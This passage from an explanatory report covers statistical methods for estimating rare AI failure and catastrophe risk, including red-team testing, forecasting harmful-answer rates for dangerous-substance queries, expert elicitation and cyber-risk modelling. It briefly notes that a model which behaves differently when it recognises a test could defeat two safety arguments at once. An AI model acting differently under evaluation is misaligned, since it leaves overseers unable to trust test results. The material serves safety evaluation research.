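If n tests produce no failures, the rule of three gives 3/n as the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, the testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The rule works well when n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when many surgeons were reporting complication rates of zero.

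After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If people send the released model a billion queries a day, the test results are compatible with 300,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure.

The figure of 300,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper bounds as cautious estimates in later calculations can backfire. For example, a company that did this would treat a model with 1,000 clean tests as ten times as dangerous as one with 10,000, although the only known difference is the amount of testing. The paper instead proposes starting from a prior, an estimate based on everything else known about the danger, and updating it with the test results. This is sensible if people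 already know something about the danger. But for a harm that has never happened, two analysts can start from very different priors, and a clean test may do little to reduce the difference between their estimates.

The number of failures also depends on what counts as one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of queries, as above, under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, a wider one adds every answer that isn't a refusal, and the broadest adds gibberish.

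Clean results are much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a flawed model would pass a test without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 520 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
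| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails once in 100 queries would almost never pass every prompt, so a result with no failures is strong evidence that the model's failure rate is lower than that. But a model that fails once in 10,000 queries would usually also pass them all. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to detect many everyday harms but far too few to detect the rarest.

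The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but often they aren't. Many benchmark prompts are rewordings of a small number of templates, so a model that refuses one prompt is likely to refuse others from the same template. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group of related prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 tests without a failure are then equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises from 300,000 failures a day to roughly a million.

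A red-teaming expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has run one trial, not 100. But a single campaign can provide strong evidence if it separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the same campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by only a third.

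To know whether a red-teaming campaign can detect a dangerous model, testers need to try it on one they already know is dangerous. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers find the danger. Publishing that rate would make it much easier to interpret a red team's failure to find anything.

### Making the test resemble real use

The rule of three applies only to queries drawn in the same way as the test queries. If a model fails only on requests in Welsh, a test without any Welsh will show no failures. This is the most serious limit on the method, because running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

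Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 queries from real users. On one measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. Attackers also write differently from ordinary users, so this gap doesn't prove that the benchmarks represent attackers badly. Checking that would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

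OpenAI's deployment simulation method gets closer to real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how staff take a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in service, cut each one off before an answer, and have the new model write that answer. They count each kind of misbehaviour to predict how often it will occur after release, then check the prediction by making the same measurements on the new model's real conversations.

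OpenAI reports that this simulation improved its estimates for several models in the GPT-5 series and revealed new kinds of misbehaviour before release. Real conversations also give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. However, the simulation covers only one answer at a time, so it may miss what happens when a user replies and persists.

Checking predictions against what happened is a big improvement, but it works best for behaviour that is common enough to count. If 200 conversations in a billion were serious attempts to make a weapon, a random sample of a million would probably contain none. Attackers also change their methods when a new model comes out, so even a perfect sample of last month's attacks could be a misleading guide to attacks on the new model.

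### Kinds of failure that testers haven't seen

In the methods described so far, testers knew what failure they were looking for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet.

The idea goes back to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, and a standard example is counting species. If many of the species a naturalist has caught have turned up only once, there are probably many more to find. The classic estimate of the chance that the next animal will belong to a new species is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals caught. Similarly, if 1,000 test sessions produced 40 kinds of failure that each appeared once, the chance that the next session will produce a new kind of failure is about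 4%.

Developers usually check test results as they come in and stop when the numbers seem good enough, rather than fixing the number of tests in advance, so they are likely to stop during a lucky streak. Li and colleagues therefore designed an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks the results.

One method for deciding when to stop testing works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure in each session is still above some level, such as 10%. The gambler wins a little money when a session contains no new kind of failure and loses some when it contains one. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make a profit and has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. If the money does grow that much, the developer can reject the claim with 95% confidence and stop testing.

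Li and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had identified 538 kinds of failure. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. That bound is useful for deciding whether a coding tool is ready for customers, but the probabilities that matter for a catastrophe are far lower.

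### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

An ordinary test treats two refused requests the same, even if one would produce a harmful answer once in 50 attempts and the other would produce none in thousands. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several small models. When asked once, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%.

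Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used these hidden differences in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that had not yet appeared. They first measured how likely each test query was to produce the behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability.

Next, they transformed each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

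Most of the probabilities are just above zero, and the score spreads them out. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect the highest scores to fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.

The researchers then fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. In a release with 100,000 queries, for example, the most dangerous query should be about as bad as the worst 1 in 100,000, so the researchers took the line's value at that point.

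The table below gives an invented example. Testers have tried 1,000 queries, enough to estimate the scores of the worst 1 in 100 and the worst 1 in 1,000. The score rises by 0.41 between these two, and the forecast assumes it will rise by the same amount with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Query | Score | Probability of harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
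| Worst 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Each of the 1,000 queries would be unlikely to produce a harmful answer if the testers asked it once. But in a release with a hundred times as many queries, somebody would probably send one that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

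Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances (10 chemical and 9 biological). For each substance, they had a version of Claude trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked them against the full set. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one prepared harmful answer, or of a keyword in it, rather than of every possible harmful answer.

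One set of forecasts estimated the fraction of queries that would give the keyword a high probability, in cases where such queries were too rare to expect even one in the test sample. The average error was 0.84 orders of magnitude (a factor of about seven) with 100 test queries and 0.76 (a factor of about six) with 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a forecast with an error of 0.76 would be about 1 in 17,000 or 1 in 575,000.

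A more conventional method did far worse. The researchers also fitted a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, to all the test queries. Its average error rose from 3.31 with 100 queries to 4.04 with 1,000, or from a factor of about 2,000 to about 11,000. The error came mainly from underestimating the extreme queries, which can happen even when a curve describes typical queries well.

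The advantage was smaller when Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the worst query would be. Their method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, against 2.4 for the log-normal curve, a factor of 250. Underestimates, which give a developer false confidence, made up 34% of their method's forecasts and 72% of the log-normal curve's.

The largest forecasts that Jones and colleagues checked covered about a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means covering a million times as many. They think this takes only slightly more extrapolation because the line is drawn on a logarithmic scale, but it is twice as far along that scale as they checked, and the effect of a small error in the slope grows with distance. The line also depends on just ten queries, and the researchers assumed that test queries and real queries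 come from the same source, which isn't true when a determined attacker chooses the queries.

Measuring the elicitation probabilities may take thousands of attempts per query. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal workings so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from it, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model gives a certain answer once in 10 attempts and the original once in 100,000, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth. The method matched the results of brute-force testing while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

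They also found that innocent rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the probability for another, and forecasts need to cover many wordings.

### Low-probability estimation

Other researchers try to estimate the probability of a rare output directly, even if they never see it. Wu and Hilton (2024) describe this problem, which they call low-probability estimation, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used language models with only one, two or four layers so that they could measure the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They picked output tokens (words or parts of words) that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. They then tested how well each method could estimate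 those probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model, too few to expect to see the token even once.

Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Importance sampling, this time, meant searching for inputs that made the rare token more likely. Activation extrapolation estimates how often the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, would reach a state that produces the rare token. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it works only if the search finds at least some inputs that trigger the output, and the most worrying failures may be ones that testers can't find. Wu and Hilton therefore stayed interested in activation extrapolation.

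In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* improved on the second approach with a technique called splitting, which treats a rare event as a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be six steps in a row that each have a 1-in-10 chance, since 0.1⁶ = 0.000001.

The method starts with many sets of activations that are typical of ordinary inputs and scores each by how close it is to producing the target token. It sets a threshold that a fair fraction of them pass, discards the rest and copies those that passed. It then changes the copies slightly, keeping them above the threshold and reasonably typical of the model. It raises the threshold and repeats the process until the target token is the top-ranked output. The estimate is the product of the fractions that passed in each round.

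Parulekar and Liu also changed how researchers grade such estimates. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gave a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, which suits safety work. But the penalty was infinite for an estimate of zero, and some methods often produce zeros. Parulekar and Liu's rule calculates the penalty as

penalty = ∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

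where q is the true probability and p the estimate. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The exponent α sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. At 1.5 the two are treated about equally, and at higher values low guesses cost more. Whatever the setting, a researcher gets the best expected score by reporting an honest estimate.

The ranking of the methods depended on α, the relative penalty for underestimates and overestimates. When the penalties were roughly equal, splitting beat the strongest older method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly matched it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized heavily, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate. A company therefore has to decide how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm before it can choose the best method.

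Neither paper comes close to measuring a dangerous behaviour in a current model. The inputs were random strings of tokens, and the "behaviour" was a single token. Splitting can also reach activations that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu call their technique "not a formal safety-certification method". The field is worth developing because it might eventually cover failures that no tester can trigger, but staff can't yet use it to support a release decision.

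### From an output to a catastrophe

These methods estimate how often a model produces outputs that a person or program can recognise as failures. They can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe in the world, even with more testing of the model.

Most of the 300,000 possible failures a day would cause no harm, because the people who received the answers would be curious, joking or unable to act on them. But a single answer might be enough to cause a catastrophe if it reached a capable group at the right moment. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the rate of harmful answers, a company would also need figures for what happens outside the company, and these come mostly from specialists' judgement.

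Analysts also cannot apply the rule of three to history, because it provides too few observations. If four years pass without a catastrophe caused by AI, they need the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/4), which gives a 95% upper bound of 53% on the annual probability of one. Analysts have to wait for more years of data to lower this bound, whereas testers can run more queries. The calculation also assumes that the probability was the same in all four years, although the models improved enormously over that time.

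Sampling also can't limit expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage, as Li and colleagues point out. For instance, three billion clean tests would still allow an event with a probability of one in a billion per query. If that event killed a billion people, the expected harm could be as high as one death per query.

Staff can still use output rates to compare a new model with the last one, or to find out whether a filter has cut harmful answers by a factor of 10 or 1,000. But any very low estimate of the probability of catastrophe requires a longer argument, in which the output rate is one step.

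### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such low probabilities are hard to believe. They were writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when some people feared that a new particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, might destroy the Earth. If a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, they argue, this is the probability only if the report's reasoning is sound. The full probability is

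P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument has a serious flaw.

In their example, the report's figure of one in a billion is P(X|A). The argument looks very solid, so they give it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, a catastrophe remains unlikely, and they put that at 1 in 1,000 too:

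P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the result. If the report's estimate had been 10%, the same correction would have barely changed it.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is probably an underestimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The background theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth without knowing about radioactivity. The model of the particular case can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo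 nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium. Finally, the calculation can contain an error, such as the mix-up of imperial and metric units that led NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999.

Safety arguments for particle accelerators have had flaws too. One influential analysis put the risk from an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to measure. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though people could only ever find themselves on a planet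 that had survived. Correcting for this lowered the estimated risk, but nobody could have known that it would before the flaw was discovered.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case, in which a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance of a mistake in the physics is so much greater than that that the exponent is almost irrelevant.

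Ord and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. They answer that an estimate of one in a billion can fall only slightly but could rise a great deal. The second is that their own argument might be flawed. They reply that even with a 90% chance that they are wrong, the estimate in their example would rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

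The weakest part of the method is P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument against it fails. Nobody knows this probability, and the result depends directly on the guess. If it were also one in a billion, the correction would disappear. Ord and colleagues accept that the number is very hard to estimate, but they think anyone who uses a tiny value should have to defend it.

Risk estimates are probably much more likely to be flawed for AI than for particle physics, where the theories have passed decades of precise tests. Even the UK AI Security Institute was wrong about how soon a model would solve Zero Energy. Suppose a company estimates the risk from one threat model at one in a million. If there is a 1-in-100 chance that the analysts missed an easier route to the harm, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if they did, the total risk rises to about 11 in a million.

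Companies can reduce this problem with a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used two such arguments. Established physics implies that any tiny black holes would evaporate. Even if they didn't, the survival of very dense stars under constant cosmic-ray strikes shows that such black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

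An AI company can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, and that its safeguards would stop anyone from using that ability if the model had it. Both arguments may rest on tests of the same model, so they may not be independent. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, both can fail together, and multiplying their chances of failure would greatly understate the risk.

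## Expert judgement and numerical risk models

Staff mostly rely on specialists for figures on what happens outside the company, such as how many people want to make a weapon and how often they would succeed. Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting probability estimates from these specialists. Some analysts use the estimates directly, and others put them into a numerical model that calculates a total risk.

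### How expert elicitation works

Organisers first choose experts who know different parts of the threat model, because a virologist may know little about how terrorist groups recruit, and an AI researcher may know little about either. The experts also need some independence from the company, whose own staff know its AI model best but have a stake in the answer.

The organisers then train the experts. People new to this kind of estimation tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so organisers can set practice questions with known answers and show the experts how often the truth fell outside their ranges. They also check that everyone understands the question in the same way, because "a major cyberattack" might mean $10 million of damage to one expert and $10 billion to another.

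Organisers ask for ranges because a single number doesn't show how sure the expert is. An expert whose best guess is 5% might be surprised by anything above 6%, or might think 40% is possible. Under the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which researchers have used in environmental risk assessment and political science, each expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the chance that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again on their own.

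The organisers must also decide how to combine the experts' estimates. Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 20%. The mean is 4.7% and the median is 1%, so the choice between them changes the expected harm almost fivefold. The expert who answered 20% accounts for 4 of the 4.7 percentage points. The mean is a reasonable choice if that expert might know something the others don't, and the median is better if that expert has probably misunderstood the question.

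Finally, organisers can check calibration, or how well stated probabilities match what happens. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated expert rates at 10% will occur. Calibration is easy to check for common events but very hard for rare ones. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 forecasts of "1 in 1,000", with none of the events occurring, to show that the true rate is no higher than that. Nobody has such a record for catastrophes, so organisers can only test experts on related questions and hope that the skill carries over.

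### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In the Delphi method, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Anonymity keeps a famous name from carrying extra weight, and anyone who misread a question can correct their answer in a later round. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries.

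The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new AI-specific protections, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or other harm that the researchers considered comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

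The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, participants saw charts of the previous round's ratings, along with other experts' comments, and could change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, five were still above 10% and all 24 were at 5% or more. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

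| Risk | Experts with relevant knowledge | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This range measures how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

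The percentages are means, so they may not match any one expert's view, and a minority with very high estimates can raise them a lot. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe. In the comments on misaligned AI, one expert expected that by 2030 models would complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, which could allow sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Others thought that AI systems don't have goals of their own.

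### Selection, overlap and anchoring

The panel was partly self-selected. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and through referrals, and 163 of them took part. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer three rounds of questions about its dangers, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may be more concerned than experts in general. Participants also rated only the risks they knew about, and people who chose to study AI-enabled weapons probably already thought the subject was important.

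All the experts, whatever their specialty, could name up to three risks that worried them most. The weapons and cyberattacks category came first, chosen by 26.8%. This suggests that its high position doesn't depend only on weapons specialists rating their own subject, although the whole panel may still be unusually worried.

The risks also overlap. If an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, that would plausibly belong under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads companies to release unsafe systems, so any resulting disaster would usually belong under another heading too.

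This makes it easy to misread the figure of 18 risks. If each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in five years and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they were mostly different descriptions of the same few disasters, the chance could be close to the highest single figure, about 21%. The researchers didn't ask about the combined chance and warn readers not to infer one.

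Participants saw the group's ratings between rounds, and the survey software filled in their own earlier answers. Some of the agreement in the final round may therefore come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, rather than from better reasoning.

The answer scale may also have anchored the experts' estimates. An expert with no idea how bad a risk was might have spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the study's two highest averages of 21.5% and 21.0%. This doesn't show that the experts were guessing, since they rated some risks much lower than others. But a scale with five boxes makes it easier to give catastrophe 5% or 10% than one in 10,000. Researchers could test this by asking a second group for odds, such as "1 in 10" or "1 in 10,000", and comparing the results.

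The Delphi study's definition of catastrophe causes a further problem, because a rise in ordinary cybercrime could meet its financial threshold of $100 billion. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a 20% rise would be enough. The Delphi researchers first planned a threshold of $10 billion but raised it after a trial run because current damage already exceeded that figure. One expert may have been thinking of more online fraud and another of a pandemic, and both would have put their points in the same box.

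A company can't use the study's 21% figure as the probability that AI-enabled weapons will kill a million people by 2030. The study is more useful for ranking risks and for showing that specialists expect moderate precautions to help. Even the ranking needs care, because a threshold in dollars is easier to picture for cyberattacks than for the gradual loss of privacy.

### Experts and trained forecasters

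Specialists in a subject aren't necessarily good at predicting it. Researchers sometimes ask them the same questions as superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects. The best-known comparison for extreme risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results appeared in 2023. In such exercises, specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, so Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament as a reason for caution about their own results.

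Estimates of AI risk can differ very widely. Saeri and colleagues quote tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, a 35-fold range. Even the highest of these is about a sixtieth of the Delphi study's figure for dangerous capabilities. Much of this difference must come from the definitions, though nobody knows how much, since the tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. The Delphi results are closer to those of public forecasting websites, but only "within an order of magnitude", which still allows a tenfold difference.

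No AI catastrophe on that scale has happened, but this hardly helps to show which forecasters were right. If none happens by the end of 2030, a forecaster who put the risk at 0.01% will have given the actual outcome a 99.99% chance, and one who put it at 0.35% will have given it 99.65%. The evidence would favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.003.

Forecasts of AI progress are much easier to check than forecasts of harm, as AISI's mistaken prediction about its Zero Energy range shows. But someone who underestimates how fast models improve may still overestimate how much harm they will do, so a forecaster's record on one question is only a rough guide to the other. Forecasts of smaller events that happen every year, such as ransomware attacks on hospitals, would be a better test of judgement about harm.

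### Breaking a risk into parts

An organisation can ask experts for the total risk, or it can ask about each part of a threat model and calculate the total. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, took the second approach for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December, built nine models, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each one has the same basic form:

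expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The example below uses invented numbers.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2% | × 2 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | × 1.25 |
| Expected yearly damage | $10 million | $45 million | × 4.5 |

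AI adds $35 million a year in this example. No single factor more than doubles, but the increases multiply.

The factors in the table multiply, so their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the increase is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total increase. The higher success rate accounts for ln 2 ÷ ln 4.5, or 46% of the increase, compared with 27% for the extra attackers. (Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a general method for dividing up credit, which give the same answer here.) A company that could block only one kind of help would reduce risk most by blocking the help that makes attempts more likely to succeed.

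The result is very sensitive to errors in the estimates. If each of the four numbers in the "with AI" column is too high by a factor of 1.5, the true damage with AI is about $9 million, slightly less than without it. If each is too low by the same factor, the damage is about $228 million. It would be difficult to justify choosing any one of these estimates over one that was 1.5 times larger.

### How SaferAI filled in the numbers

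Murray and colleagues started with a baseline, the risk if attackers got no significant help from AI. They drew on incident reports, police data and security companies' figures, and a specialist reviewed each risk model.

Their baseline for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses shows how much judgement this takes. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The researchers estimated that about 700 groups and individuals, known as affiliates, carried out attacks for the main criminal networks. They assumed that about 200 of these were skilled groups of around ten people, that 40% of those groups attacked businesses of the right size, that 40% of those both locked and stole data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. This left about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. They estimated that each group made about 200 attempts a year, with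 a range of 75 to 500.

Some of the available data were nearly useless. One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 for each person the researchers thought was involved. They called this "an incredibly high number" and suspected that sources defined "attempt" differently.

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, the researchers divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. It lists 14 kinds of goal, such as getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and moving from one machine to another. Each model includes only the stages whose failure would stop the attack.

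They then used scores on two sets of test problems to connect an AI model's measured ability to each stage. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The experts estimated attackers' chance of success at each stage if they had an AI model that could solve problems up to a given difficulty.

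Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave 50 sets of estimates for the small-business ransomware model, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. They then met online for a discussion led by superforecasters and gave a second round of estimates. This took so much time and money that the human experts covered only one of the nine models.

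For the other eight, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play the role of five security specialists. One human specialist checked the results for implausible numbers.

The researchers combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join quantities that affect each other's probabilities. The test score affects each stage of the attack, and each stage depends on the attackers having completed the one before. In simplified form, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

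P(success) = P(s₁|B) × P(s₂|s₁, B) × P(s₃|s₂, B) × …

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are successes at each stage and B is the AI model's score on the test problems. In the invented example, attackers with AI might have a 20% chance of getting in, then a 25% chance of spreading through the network, then a 40% chance of getting paid. Multiplying these gives the 2% in the table. If AI helped only with getting in, and attackers without it had a 10% chance at that stage, their overall chance would be 1%.

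Each estimate is a range, so the researchers calculated a range of possible totals by repeated random sampling, known as Monte Carlo simulation. For each sample, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value from that expert's range for every factor, and multiplies the values. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. All the values in a sample come from the same expert because an expert who expects AI to help greatly at one stage may expect the same at others. Mixing experts within a sample would let their differences cancel out and make the total look more certain than it is.

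### Estimated harm and uncertainty

The study's "current" level of AI ability was that of the best AI models in autumn 2025. At that level, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine risk models. The largest relative increase was in email fraud by amateurs, where AI can help criminals research their targets and write convincing messages. Estimated damage was significantly higher still for an AI model that could solve every problem in both test sets. No single factor was responsible for the increase across all nine risk models.

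In the other two models, which cover state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, damage appeared to fall. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the AI estimators predicted that the tools would mislead attackers or slow them down. The estimators' ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the very high values that raise an average. This narrowing is a flaw in the method, so the apparent fall is poor evidence that AI makes espionage less harmful.

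In a separate survey, GovAI asked a small group of experts about a more extreme kind of attack, computer worms that destroy data. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to build such worms was widely available. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

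Experts in SaferAI's study disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and they disagreed more when the AI was assumed to be more capable. Some thought AI would increase the number of attackers by bringing in new criminals. Others replied that the main barrier to joining a ransomware network isn't technical, since one network had asked new affiliates for a one-bitcoin deposit. Estimates of the probability of success at each stage varied less, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100%. But the experts were very unsure whether an AI model that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom.

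For the small-business ransomware model, the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimate of the total added risk was in some cases more than ten times the AI's. The AI also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI model, which makes no sense because the more capable model could by definition do everything the weaker one could. Eight of the nine sets of results rely on these AI estimates.

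The human experts weren't fully consistent either. Murray and colleagues expected experts whose estimates were far from the group's to give wider ranges, to allow for the possibility that they were wrong. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The researchers didn't measure the experts' calibration against known answers.

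The study also leaves out things that matter for extreme risk. Its models assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no effective safeguards, and that defenders don't respond. The researchers favoured kinds of attack that were common in the past, and they acknowledge that the method can't cover an entirely new kind. The models estimate the average yearly loss rather than the chance of a very large disaster. Experts find extreme losses hard to estimate by intuition, and Murray and colleagues think analysts should model them separately.

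The indicators have also become outdated quickly. Mythos Preview has saturated Cybench, and once a model reaches the maximum score, a risk estimate that depends on that score stops rising even if the actual danger keeps increasing.

### The dispute over numbers

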